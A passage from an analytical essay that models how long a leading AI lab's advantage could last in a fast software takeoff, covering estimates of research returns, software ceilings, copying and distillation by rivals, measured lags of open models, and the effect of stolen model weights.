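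Progress still accelerates only if r is above 1, but the ratio changes much more gradually. As the leader's efficiency goes from 1 to 16 to 256, the ratio rises from 1.9 to 2.7 to 4.2 with r = 2 and falls from 2.2 to 1.4 to 1.1 with r = 0.5.

The starting pace matters too. Forethought estimates that software efficiency has recently doubled every three months, and its median guess is that full automation would make progress eight times as fast, with a doubling about every 11 days. A leader that kept this up for three months would complete eight doublings and be 256 times as efficient as the follower. With p = 0.3, however, the leader's progress multiplier would be only about five times the follower's.

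### What the estimates of r rest on

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The best data come from image recognition. Epoch AI used the number of researchers to measure effort in that field and estimated an r of 1.4, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought lists Epoch's central estimates for other fields, which range from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

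Tom Davidson, a Forethought researcher, put r at 2 in 2022 and later lowered it to 1.2. Forethought gets to 1.2 by adjusting the 1.4 from image recognition:

- It doubles the figure to 2.8, because more efficient training also produces more capable AIs, and raises it to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run.
- It cuts the 4 to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, and then to 1.7 because researchers could no longer pick up easy ideas that work only on larger hardware.
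- It subtracts another 0.5 because it expects returns to worsen by 2030.

Most of these adjustments are judgement calls, and several are larger than the difference between 1.2 and 1. Forethought therefore gives r a wide range, from 0.4 to 3.6, and about a 60% chance of being above 1.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that going from the median researcher to the superhuman AI researcher would take 5 human-only years, which implies an r of about 4. Adding 5 years to the 10 already done is 0.58 doublings of effort, and research speed would increase roughly fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. If the step took 10 years instead, r would be 2.3.

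Varying this guess in the previous section therefore also varied r. The one-year guess implies an r of about 17, and the 25-year guess implies 1.3. With the 10-year guess, the takeoff would last about 27 months instead of 10.3. A follower three months behind would then have a multiplier of 700 when the leader reached 2,000, compared with 67 in the baseline. A moderate disagreement about r therefore matters more to the follower than doubling or halving all the multipliers.

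Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson's estimate is too low, mainly because it undervalues new capabilities. Davidson measures how much less computing power a new algorithm needs to match an old AI, then doubles r to allow for things that only the new AI can do. They don't think doubling is enough. They point out that the chess champion Magnus Carlsen could study for billions of years and still lose to the best chess programs, so no amount of human study would match the better algorithm.

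Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, agrees that quantity cannot always replace quality. Tadepalli finds it implausible that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, as the standard model implies. Tadepalli instead models research as many separate tasks, only some of which AI can do. More capable AI can do more of these tasks, while more efficient AI does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do.

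In this model, progress keeps accelerating only if efficiency and capability improvements both have returns above 1, because neither can make up for a lack of the other. When only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit overall progress, while a laboratory that improves only capability has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency has the lower return in 80% of them, which weakens the case for a high r based on new capabilities. At r = 1.07, the simple growth law with p = 1 would raise the ratio between the two laboratories only from 2.0 to 2.6 while the leader's efficiency rose 256-fold.

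Other recent estimates are a little higher. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite work by Ho and Whitfill that puts r between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at those values after full automation and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. Three months would then bring two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

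### Experiments and the measurement of software progress

The need for experiments and data may well also limit software progress. In terms of r, Erdil and Barnett's objection, as Kokotajlo and Lifland summarise it, is that this need probably puts r near or below 1, or would soon push it there.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) raises a more basic difficulty. If thinking can't readily replace experiments, a fixed supply of chips caps useful research effort, however many AIs a laboratory runs. An r above 1 would then not be enough for an explosion, because software would have to be able to explode even with a constant number of human researchers. Forethought's model avoids this limit by assuming that labour and compute can replace each other just well enough for more labour always to help. Tadepalli's model leaves out compute for experiments, so its 49%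 does not include this risk.

The problem is less serious if small experiments can show what will work in large models. Chan and colleagues say the limited data rule out an explosion if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they must. As evidence that small experiments can be enough, Forethought points out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. However, predicting how a known design will behave at a larger scale is easier than finding out which new design will scale best.

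The measurements themselves are also in doubt. A 2026 essay in a newsletter from Epoch AI collects estimates of how fast software reduces the training compute needed for a given capability, which range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The writer guesses about 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, and gives two reasons to distrust the usual interpretation of these figures.

Better training data may account for most of the improvement, in which case counting new algorithms misses much of what researchers have achieved. Some algorithms also help more as training runs get larger. In one set of experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in a run with thirty times the compute. Extrapolating to a very large run gives a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from this and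 later changes, with most of it coming from two innovations. This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, but if it is even roughly right, laboratories got much of their "software" progress by buying chips and would not get it in a takeoff with fixed compute.

This lowers r, while faster software progress raises it. Several earlier estimates of r assumed that software improved by a factor of 3 a year. Assuming a factor of 10 would roughly double those estimates, because r counts doublings and a factor of 10 contains about twice as many as a factor of 3. The Epoch writer thinks the increase would be several-fold. After weighing both corrections, the writer considers an explosion less likely than before but still possible, and puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a single year at about 15%. According to *the software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*,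 experts disagree so much mainly because the evidence is weak.

If r is just below 1, the leader's relative advantage would shrink gradually even if it made no mistakes and the follower copied nothing. For a race, this possibility deserves as much attention as the possibility that r is 2 or 4.

### How many years of progress fit into one

Forethought combined its ranges for r, for the initial speedup and for the limits of software in a simulation that begins when AI can do all AI research. The simulation gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress in one year or less, and about a 20% chance of at least ten years of progress in that time. The chances of the same amounts of progress in four months are about 40% and 10%.

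These are years of overall progress, half of which has recently come from extra compute, so three of them equal about six years of software progress. If that progress came at an even pace over twelve months, a three-month lead would be worth 1.5 human-only years. If ten years of overall progress came in one year, the same lead would be worth 5. Both gaps are far smaller than the baseline's 106 human-only years. Forethought gives about a 20% chance that takeoff will be faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland's median.

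Forethought calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and does not put much faith in the exact numbers. The model still shows that there is a wide range of outcomes between a fizzle and the AI 2027 scenario. For example, AI research could go several times as fast as it does now without making a follower three months behind hopelessly obsolete.

The time it takes to train a new AI could also slow both laboratories. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more, as long as the entire lead in the example. A laboratory could shorten its runs by using some of its efficiency gains for speed. With a thirtyfold gain, it could cut a run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better AI. When Forethought added retraining to its simulation in this way, the results hardly changed.

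### What happens at the ceiling

Software can't improve forever on fixed hardware. No program will give a pocket calculator the abilities of a human expert. Suppose that efficiency follows the law for r = 2 until it reaches 256 and then stops growing. The leader reaches this ceiling after 8.1 months, when it is 43 times as efficient as the follower. A month later the ratio is 22, and a month after that it is 8. The follower catches up when it reaches the ceiling after 11.1 months, three months after the leader.

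A ceiling on software progress makes even an explosive lead temporary, unless the leader has used its three months to keep the follower from catching up. But the follower closes most of the gap at the very end. The leader is still far ahead for two of the three months, so the peak ratio is a better guide to its opportunity than the laboratories' equal finish.

Returns would probably worsen before software reaches its limit. In Forethought's model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. The leader then starts to slow down, and its relative advantage peaks soon afterwards, long before either laboratory runs out of improvements. If r starts at 3.6, the leader keeps accelerating for almost three quarters of the doublings.

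Estimates of how far AI software can improve are largely guesswork. Forethought starts with the human brain, which needs an estimated 10^24 computing operations to learn what an adult knows. If training the first AI to automate AI research takes 10^28 operations, AI could become 10,000 times as efficient just by learning as well as a person. Human learning is not the limit either, because people spend only part of their time studying anything relevant and have to pass on knowledge through language, while AIs might copy it directly. With such factors added and uncertainty allowed for, Forethought puts the total possible improvement between a million-fold and 10^16-fold. Epoch recorded a hundredfold gain over three years for GPT-2 and had no examples of much larger gains, so even the low end of Forethought's range is far outside experience.

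Other modellers set the ceiling much lower or at a similar level. The default in an economic model from Epoch is 10,000 times today's software efficiency, which Kokotajlo and Lifland consider far too low, while the default in Davidson's earlier model is a trillion times. If the ceiling is low, the gap can widen only a little even when r is high, but if it is high, the leader could be far ahead for as long as its lead in months lasts.

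Once both laboratories reach the ceiling, chips matter more than they did during the takeoff. A leader with twice as many chips as its rival can run twice as many copies of the same AI.

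## Copying and distillation by followers

So far, we have assumed that the follower makes every discovery itself. In practice, laboratories read each other's papers, hire each other's researchers and study each other's products, which reduces the number of months by which the leader is ahead. In a fast takeoff, however, the gap in research progress can keep growing even as the lead in months shrinks.

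### How research results spread

Papers spread ideas, sometimes in enough detail for others to use them at once. Kyle Dotterrer, a US Army captain writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, argues that rivals now replicate AI breakthroughs within months or even weeks because papers, open models and researchers cross borders. He thinks chips and the skill of adapting a model to a particular job spread much less easily. A leader could also stop publishing.

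A new product shows rivals that something is possible, even if its maker explains little. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the broad outline of its design, but within seven months of its introduction had a program that scored 80% on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. Several laboratories also had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. The Epoch writer heard by word of mouth that Anthropic had one about two weeks after the announcement. But OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it, which would make the true delay longer.

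Researchers who change jobs take with them knowledge that nobody has written down, such as which experiments failed. The delay before a rival gains this knowledge varies, and leaders can gain it as well as followers. Researchers have left OpenAI for smaller companies like Mistral, but the richest laboratories pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at the Chinese company DeepSeek, even after adjusting for living costs. Followers don't have to hire from abroad, though. Dotterrer cites an analysis which found that almost half of the roughly 200 authors behind DeepSeek's R1 model had studied only in China.

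Some companies publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download, run and modify these models from the day of release. Such open-weight models help everyone who is behind their makers, but they do little to help anyone catch a leader that keeps its own weights private. The leader can also learn from the open models.

A follower that immediately understands a new method still needs perhaps three months to train a model with it, while the leader keeps advancing. Copying also doesn't replace experiments. As Epoch AI points out, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, which they presumably wouldn't do if they could learn everything they needed from others.

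### What distillation transfers

Distillation means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger model (the teacher). The developer gives the teacher many tasks and trains the student to produce similar answers. In the original, stricter sense, the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to all possible outputs. An outside company often gets only the teacher's finished text, which contains less information.

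Distillation needs little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models using about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens (pieces of text about the size of a short word). On a mathematics competition where R1 scored 79.8%, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1's total, scored 72.6%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 28.9%.

Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let a laboratory approach the leader's broad abilities with several times less compute. The savings are much larger on some individual tests, but a distilled model that does well on those may do poorly elsewhere. The Epoch writer admits that the evidence for the broader estimate is thin. One example, the open model Olmo 3, outperformed comparable models after training on a sixth as much data, but distillation was only one part of its training. The writer doubts that distillation can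 make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute, which is roughly what many Chinese and open-model companies face.

Distillation is also mainly a way to catch up, because a student model learns what its teacher can already do. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert points out that strong reasoning across many kinds of task usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. A laboratory that distils still has to build the training environments and pay for the compute. It also needs the teacher's outputs, so it cannot distil a model that the leader uses only inside its own laboratory.

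### The laboratories' accusations

In 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each contained about 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, they would total 100 billion tokens, 25 times what DeepSeek used to distil R1. Lambert thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training.

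Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, says Chinese laboratories are close to the frontier because of their talent, gaps in export controls on chips, and large-scale distillation, which it calls systematic industrial espionage. OpenAI, Google and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, have also condemned such distillation. The White House published a memo about it, and a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to address it.

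Anthropic is asking for legislation, and it has a commercial interest in restricting its competitors. Its claim that Chinese laboratories distil Claude is easier to accept than its claim that they could not keep up without doing so. Anthropic estimates that American models are "at least several months" ahead, but does not say how much of the hoped-for increase in that lead to 12 to 24 months would come from restricting distillation rather than from tighter chip controls.

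Outsiders can't easily check who has copied whom. One method is to compare the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often. Judging by these comparisons, DeepSeek seems to have switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini. The Epoch writer is unsure how much weight to give such evidence, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

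A rival's quick release is poor evidence of distillation. Fast Company Middle East reported that Z.ai released GLM-5, a model similar to Anthropic's Claude Opus, within a week of Anthropic's release. It added that nobody had suggested GLM-5 borrowed from Claude Opus. A week is too short to distil and train a large model, so Z.ai must have done most of the work before Anthropic's release.

### Adding copying to the model

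The catch-up rate, c, is the fraction of the progress gap, per year, that the follower closes by learning from the leader. Let S_L and S_F be the progress of the leader and the follower. The leader advances as before, and the follower's rule gets one more term:

dS_F/dt = m(S_F) + c × (S_L − S_F).

The follower copies continuously, and the catch-up rate c applies to the gap that remains, so a rate of 1 per year doesn't close the whole gap in a year. If both laboratories' own research advanced them equally, copying would halve the gap every 0.69/c years, or about every 8.3 months for c = 1.

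For a small gap, the reasoning used earlier for public research gives two results:

1. The leader's better AI widens the gap at the proportional rate m′(S), the multiplier's gain per human-only year, while copying narrows it at rate c. The gap therefore grows at the rate m′(S) − c.
2. The calendar lead is the gap divided by the laboratories' speed, which itself grows at the rate m′(S). The lead therefore changes at the rate m′(S) − c − m′(S) = −c.

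The calendar lead therefore shrinks at rate c, however fast the two laboratories accelerate. But the progress gap grows whenever the multiplier rises by more than c per human-only year.

In the baseline, m′(S) = m × ln(b/a) / H, where a and b are the multipliers at the start and end of a stage and H is its human-only time. For a leader that has just finished its superhuman coder, m′(S) is 5 × 1.609 / 4 = 2.0 per year. To keep the progress gap from growing, the follower's copying must be fast enough to halve the gap on its own every 0.69/2.0 years, or about every four months. The table repeats this calculation for other points in the takeoff.

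| Point in the takeoff | Multiplier | Catch-up rate needed, per year | Copying must halve the gap every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder finished | 5 | 2.0 | 4 months |
| Just before the superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 10 | 25 days |
| Just after it | 25 | 3.0 | 12 weeks |
| Just before the superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 30 | 8 days |
| Just after it | 250 | 5.5 | 6½ weeks |
| Just before artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | 44 | 6 days |

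The required rate drops after each milestone because the forecast assumes that each doubling of the multiplier takes much more work in the next stage. In reality the change would probably be smoother, but by the end of every stage, followers could still hardly meet the required rate by copying through papers, hiring or products.

Followers can copy far more slowly today and still stop the gap from growing. If AI research assistance raises a laboratory's multiplier from 1.2 to 1.4 over a year, the multiplier gains about 0.15 per human-only year, so copying only has to halve the gap every four and a half years. Followers' success at keeping up now is therefore weak evidence that they could keep up during a takeoff.

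### Copying during the baseline takeoff

The two results apply only to small gaps, and the gap at the end of the baseline takeoff is not small, so the next table comes from solving the equation numerically. The follower starts copying in month 3, when it finishes its superhuman coder and is 1.7 human-only years behind. The columns after the first describe the moment when the leader reaches artificial superintelligence. The lag in the second column is the time since the leader was at the follower's current level. Like all results from this model, these figures are illustrative.

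| Copying halves the gap every | Lag | Follower's multiplier | Progress gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| (no copying) | 3 months | 67 | 106 human-only years |
| 12 months | 1.4 months | about 330 | 83 human-only years |
| 4 months | 2 weeks | about 700 | 48 human-only years |
| 1 month | less than a day | about 1,900 | 2 human-only years |

Slow copying makes a bigger difference than the small-gap formula suggests. If copying halves the gap once a year, the final lag is 1.4 months, while the formula predicts 2.0. In a fast takeoff, the leader makes so much progress in three months that copying even a modest fraction of the gap greatly helps a follower with a much slower AI. The follower ends up with a superintelligent AI researcher instead of a merely superhuman one.

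In the third row, the lag falls from three months to two weeks while the progress gap grows from 1.7 to 48 human-only years. Someone who measured the gap only in months would conclude that the follower is catching up quickly, even though it is falling further behind in accumulated research.

A constant catch-up rate may overstate how much copying helps the follower, because it assumes that when the leader makes ten times as many discoveries, the follower copies ten times as many. If copying instead takes a fixed time, because somebody has to notice a result, understand it and train a new model, its value depends on the length of that delay. A follower that can copy everything after one month is never more than one month behind. But if copying takes four months, it doesn't help a follower that is three months behind, which will make the same discovery itself before the copy is ready.

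The delays described above were two weeks to seven months, plus up to three months to train the model. Over most of that range, copying is too slow to help a follower three months behind in a ten-month takeoff. AI could also speed up copying by reading papers, reconstructing methods and running tests. It is much less likely to speed up a rival's publication schedule or a researcher's decision to change jobs.

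### Measured lags

Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones, which only their developers can download. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the blogger yaroslavvb (2026), uses an index from the company Artificial Analysis. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 LessWrong post, combines about 110 comparisons from 17 benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects more recent results on cyber tasks and other skills.

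| Source | Measure | Open models' lag |
|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index, June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Capabilities Index, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| AISI | Short cyber tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Reasoning about furniture assembly, September 2026 | about 7 months |
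| *How far behind are open models* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The estimated lag between open and closed models can change by months depending on the method. Epoch's four-month estimate is based on a lenient test, which treats an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better. If the open model must score higher, the estimate is six months.

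The difference between public and private benchmarks probably matters more. Developers can tune a model to public questions, and open-model companies seem to do this more. The LessWrong writers suspect that the lag on real work is even longer than on private benchmarks. But the testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty setup there could make the models look worse than they are.

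All these figures measure how long ago the best closed models were as good as today's best open model, so they also cannot show how long open models will need to match today's closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open model that Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index and matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60. AISI found that GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's February model on short cyber tasks, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged it significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. Two of those models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had brought some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI says its GLM-5.2 result does not predict whether open models will repeat them.

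It is also unclear whether the lag is growing. On Epoch's index, the lag averaged 3 months between January 2023 and October 2025 and rose to 4 months in early 2026. According to the LessWrong post, it has grown since January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. But for cyber skills, AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in 2026.

The best open models are mostly Chinese, so the same figures give a rough idea of how far China lags the United States. When the LessWrong analysis is limited to Chinese open models, its results from mid-2024 onward are almost the same. However, some Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, keep their best models closed. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between the two countries may be widening.

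The leading American laboratories are much closer to each other. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the lead on Epoch's index switched between OpenAI and Google four times. Google's Gemini 3 Pro led for 23 days before OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overtook it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro led for 14 days. Some of these models were less than a point apart, well within the index's margin of error.

Such changes fit a lead of weeks to a few months better than a lead of a year. They don't prove that one laboratory's research overtook the other's, because two equally good laboratories that each release a model every three months, six weeks apart, would swap places every six weeks.

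### What the lags imply about the catch-up rate

A follower with less compute would fall further behind each month if it learned nothing from the leader. If it works at a fraction k of the leader's pace at the same level, the leader gains 1 − k months per month, measuring the lag backwards as the benchmarks do. Copying reduces the lag at the rate c. For small gaps, the two effects balance when

lag = (1 − k) / c,

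with the lag in years. Neither laboratory's multiplier appears in the formula, so the lag would settle at the same number of months in a slow or a fast takeoff, provided that c and k stayed the same.

This may be why open models have stayed a roughly constant distance behind. It also gives a rough estimate of c. If a tenth of the compute means k = 0.4, as Kokotajlo and Lifland's guess about researchers implies, a steady lag of four months requires c = 0.6 / 0.33 = 1.8 per year. At that rate, copying halves the gap about every four and a half months. If the true lag is nine months, as on private benchmarks, c is 0.8 per year and copying halves the gap about every ten months.

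Either rate would greatly help an otherwise equal follower in the baseline takeoff, as the rows for 4 and 12 months show. But both are below the 2.0 per year needed to stop the progress gap from growing at the superhuman coder milestone, and far below the 10 per year needed just before the superhuman AI researcher milestone.

The estimate depends heavily on k. A follower that works at 80% of the leader's pace needs a catch-up rate of only 0.6 to stay four months behind, so we cannot tell from the lag alone whether a follower is good at research or good at copying. For Anthropic's proposals to lengthen the lag behind the United States from 4 months to 12 with k unchanged, they would have to cut the catch-up rate by two thirds. Tighter chip controls alone could not achieve this, because even a follower that did no research of its own would be only about 6.7 months (1/1.8 years) behind.

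Other evidence comes from how quickly the training compute that followers need to match an existing model falls. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates this rate for 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, the study fits a trend to the models that reached that level with the least compute. The weighted average of these trends is a 60-fold reduction per year, and the median is 16-fold. Earlier work found a reduction of about threefold per year, but it covered only the main training run and used data up to 2023. The study forecasts a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

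If the compute needed to match a given model falls 20-fold a year, a laboratory with a tenth of the leader's training compute could match a model about nine months after the leader trained it. At 60-fold a year it would take under seven months, and at threefold about 25 months. The first two figures are close to the measured lags for companies with so little compute, while the third is much longer.

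R1 caught up faster than any of these rates predict. It passed several benchmark thresholds 4.3 months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, with perhaps a tenth of the training compute, although the estimate for o1 is a guess. Reasoning training was new, so there were probably still many easy ways to reduce the compute it needed.

The MIRI estimate may be too high, because later models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. Shah, a researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the method but agreed that threefold is too low for catch-up progress. The estimate also covers everything that makes training cheaper, including the follower's own discoveries, published ideas and distillation. It therefore measures how cheaply a laboratory can reach an old level of capability, and is only weak evidence of how quickly it could learn what the leader is discovering now.

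### Internal and released models

Outsiders measure the models a laboratory releases, but the laboratory speeds up its research with its internal models, which may be months ahead. Epoch AI warns that closed laboratories sometimes withhold their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners.

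If each laboratory waits some time between finishing a model and releasing it, the internal lag is

lag between releases + leader's wait − follower's wait.

Suppose the follower's releases come four months after the leader's equivalent ones. If the leader waits three months before releasing each model and the follower waits one, the follower is six months behind internally. If both wait equally long, the internal lag is also four months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the internal lag is shorter than four months, and the released models make the follower look further behind than it is.

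The waits before release could also change just when the lead matters most. If the leader decided during the takeoff to keep its best AI to itself, it would appear to stop progressing, and a follower that kept releasing models would seem to catch up. Meanwhile, the gap might grow from 1.7 to 106 years of human-only progress without showing up on any public benchmark.

Keeping models internal also lowers the catch-up rate, because rivals can't distil them or learn from a released product what is possible. In the baseline, if the leader released its superhuman coder immediately but nothing after it, a follower might use distillation to get its own coder in month 1 instead of month 3. This would cut its lag to one month and the final gap to 70 human-only years, as in the earlier table of different leads. If the leader waited two months before releasing the coder and distilling it took another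 month, the follower would gain nothing, because it would have finished its own coder by then.

The leader could keep some of its revenue by selling access only to older or weaker models, which would limit distillation to what those models can do. It would also have to keep its researchers from leaving with what they know. Even then, a rival could steal the internal model's weights and have the whole model without needing to train on its outputs.

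## Theft of model weights

A rival that steals a model's weights gets all of the model's abilities, including its ability to help with research. Distillation passes on only some of them. But the thief doesn't get the leader's chips or the improvements the leader makes afterwards. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain updates the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, so a stolen copy is out of date within a day.

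If the follower works at the leader's pace, its new lag is the time it needs to get the stolen model running. If this takes as long as its old lag, it gains nothing from the theft, just as with slow copying. A slower follower has more to gain, but it starts falling behind again as soon as the stolen model is running.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

Spies can also steal algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods a laboratory uses to build its models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), explains that stolen weights give the thief a working model immediately, while a stolen method may improve every model the thief trains from then on. The report's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to make language models more useful. A rival that had stolen this technique before it was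 published could have improved each new generation of its own models.

A thief needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use a stolen method. In AI 2027, Russian spies routinely steal secrets from American companies, but Russia gets little out of them because it has no major AI project. A thief needs less to use stolen weights, but still needs enough chips to run many copies of the model. The thief can also learn some of the methods used to build the model from its weights.

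Stealing the leader's model weights brings the follower up to the leader's level at once, while a steady supply of secrets helps it catch up faster. A well-placed spy can also keep reporting new discoveries that the leader makes after the weights are stolen.

Secrets are much harder to protect than weights. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates that about 2 terabytes would have to leak in a month for a leading model's weights to be stolen, but only a kilobyte for an important share of the latest secrets. (The ratio is two billion, not the million Dean gives.) Dean also estimates that about 1,000 employees at a leading American company have broad access to such secrets and could probably reproduce them from memory.

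### One chance to steal

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's research is 1.5 times as fast in early 2026 with the help of its model Agent-1. AI 2027 estimates that China could speed up its research by nearly 50% by stealing the model. That is the gain for a laboratory that had almost no help from AI before the theft. Dean gives DeepCent a research speed multiplier of 1.15 at the end of 2025, so reaching 1.5 would speed up its research by only about 30%.

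By mid-2026, DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal OpenBrain's weights, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and improve its security. China's leaders have to decide whether to steal Agent-1 now or wait for a better model and risk OpenBrain improving its security first.

If the theft stays possible, DeepCent does better to wait for Agent-2. Stealing Agent-1 would add at most 0.35 months of human-pace progress per month (1.5 − 1.15), or 2.8 months' worth by February 2027. By then Agent-2 can triple the pace of research, while DeepCent's own AIs multiply it by about 1.5. Stealing Agent-2 would therefore add about 1.5 months of progress per month and make up for the wait in less than two months. This rough comparison leaves out the time needed to set up either model.

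In the AI 2027 scenario, China's leaders wait until February 2027, then have Agent-2 stolen. With Agent-2's help, DeepCent takes about a month to get the model running efficiently on its mix of mostly inferior chips. By August, DeepCent is only two months behind.

The stolen weights probably don't explain all of this. Suppose DeepCent spends a month setting up Agent-2 and then works at half OpenBrain's pace. In the five months from then until August, it makes two and a half months' worth of OpenBrain's progress. Including the month of setup, that leaves it three and a half months behind. But DeepCent also has a spy who reports OpenBrain's secrets until August, including the design of its next model. Half pace may also be too low, since part of DeepCent's slowness comes from its weaker AI.

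The theft also leads the American president to authorise cyberattacks on DeepCent. They do little damage at first, but Dean projects that American attacks will slow DeepCent by 40% by December 2027, while Chinese attacks slow OpenBrain by only 5%. If a theft provokes or intensifies such attacks, the follower loses part of what it gained.

### Stealing the superhuman AI researcher

If the follower gets its superhuman coder three months late and works at half the leader's pace, it reaches artificial superintelligence 13.3 months after the leader without theft. In the theft scenario, the same follower steals the leader's superhuman AI researcher on the day the leader finishes it, in month 4.8, and needs d months to put it to work.

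1. The leader needs another 5.5 months to reach artificial superintelligence.
2. The follower needs 11 months for the same research, and starts d months later.
3. It therefore arrives 11 + d − 5.5 = 5.5 + d months after the leader.

With a delay of one month, the final lead is 6.5 months, about half of what it would have been without the theft. In general, if the leader is R months from artificial superintelligence at the time of the theft, and the follower's relative research pace is k, the final lead is

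d + R × (1/k − 1).

The next table varies the date of the theft and the delay, keeping k at 0.5. Like the other results, these are illustrative.

| Stolen model | Month of theft | Final lead with no delay | With a 1-month delay | With a 3-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 0 | 10.3 months | 11.3 months | 13.3 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 4.8 | 5.5 months | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
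| Superintelligent AI researcher | 8.3 | 1.9 months | 2.9 months | 4.9 months |
| Artificial superintelligence | 10.3 | none | 1 month | 3 months |

A later theft leaves the leader with a shorter lead because the slower follower has less research left to do on its own. But the follower has only a much weaker AI until then, and by waiting it risks missing its chance to steal. Suppose it can steal only once and needs a month to set up the model. If it steals the superhuman AI researcher now, it ends up 6.5 months behind. Waiting for the superintelligent AI researcher leaves it 2.9 months behind if the theft succeeds and 13.3 months behind if it fails. Waiting therefore gives the shorter lead on average only if the later theft has at least about a two-thirds chance of success.

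Theft changes the progress gap much less than it changes the lead in months. When the leader reaches artificial superintelligence, the follower that stole the superhuman AI researcher and set it up in a month is 107 human-only years behind, compared with 116 without the theft. But the theft does give the follower a much better AI, which with the leader's chips would give a multiplier of 58 instead of 13.

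### Chips after the theft

How fast the lead grows again depends largely on chips. If having half the leader's compute slows the follower only to 76% of its pace, as the surveys of researchers suggested, the final lead after the follower steals the superhuman AI researcher is the delay plus 1.7 months, instead of the delay plus 5.5 months.

The difference in compute could be much larger. Anthropic cites an estimate that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened export controls. A follower with an eleventh of the leader's compute would work at about 39% of the leader's pace by the same survey-based rule, and the lead would be 8.8 months plus the delay. If pace were proportional to compute, the lead would be about four and a half years.

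Anthropic argues that more compute also produces better algorithms. A stolen model can generate ideas for more experiments than its new owner has the chips to run.

### Repeated thefts

If the follower steals more than once, only the last theft affects the final lead. A follower that steals both the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, with a one-month delay each time, ends up 2.9 months behind, the same as if it had stolen only the superintelligent one. The first theft still gives it a better AI in the meantime and a fallback if the second theft fails.

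Suppose the half-pace follower steals the leader's newest model every three months and takes a month to set it up. The follower's AI then stays between 1 and 2.5 months behind the leader's. Even that can be a large gap in a fast takeoff, since the leader makes 70 human-only years of progress in the last month of the baseline.

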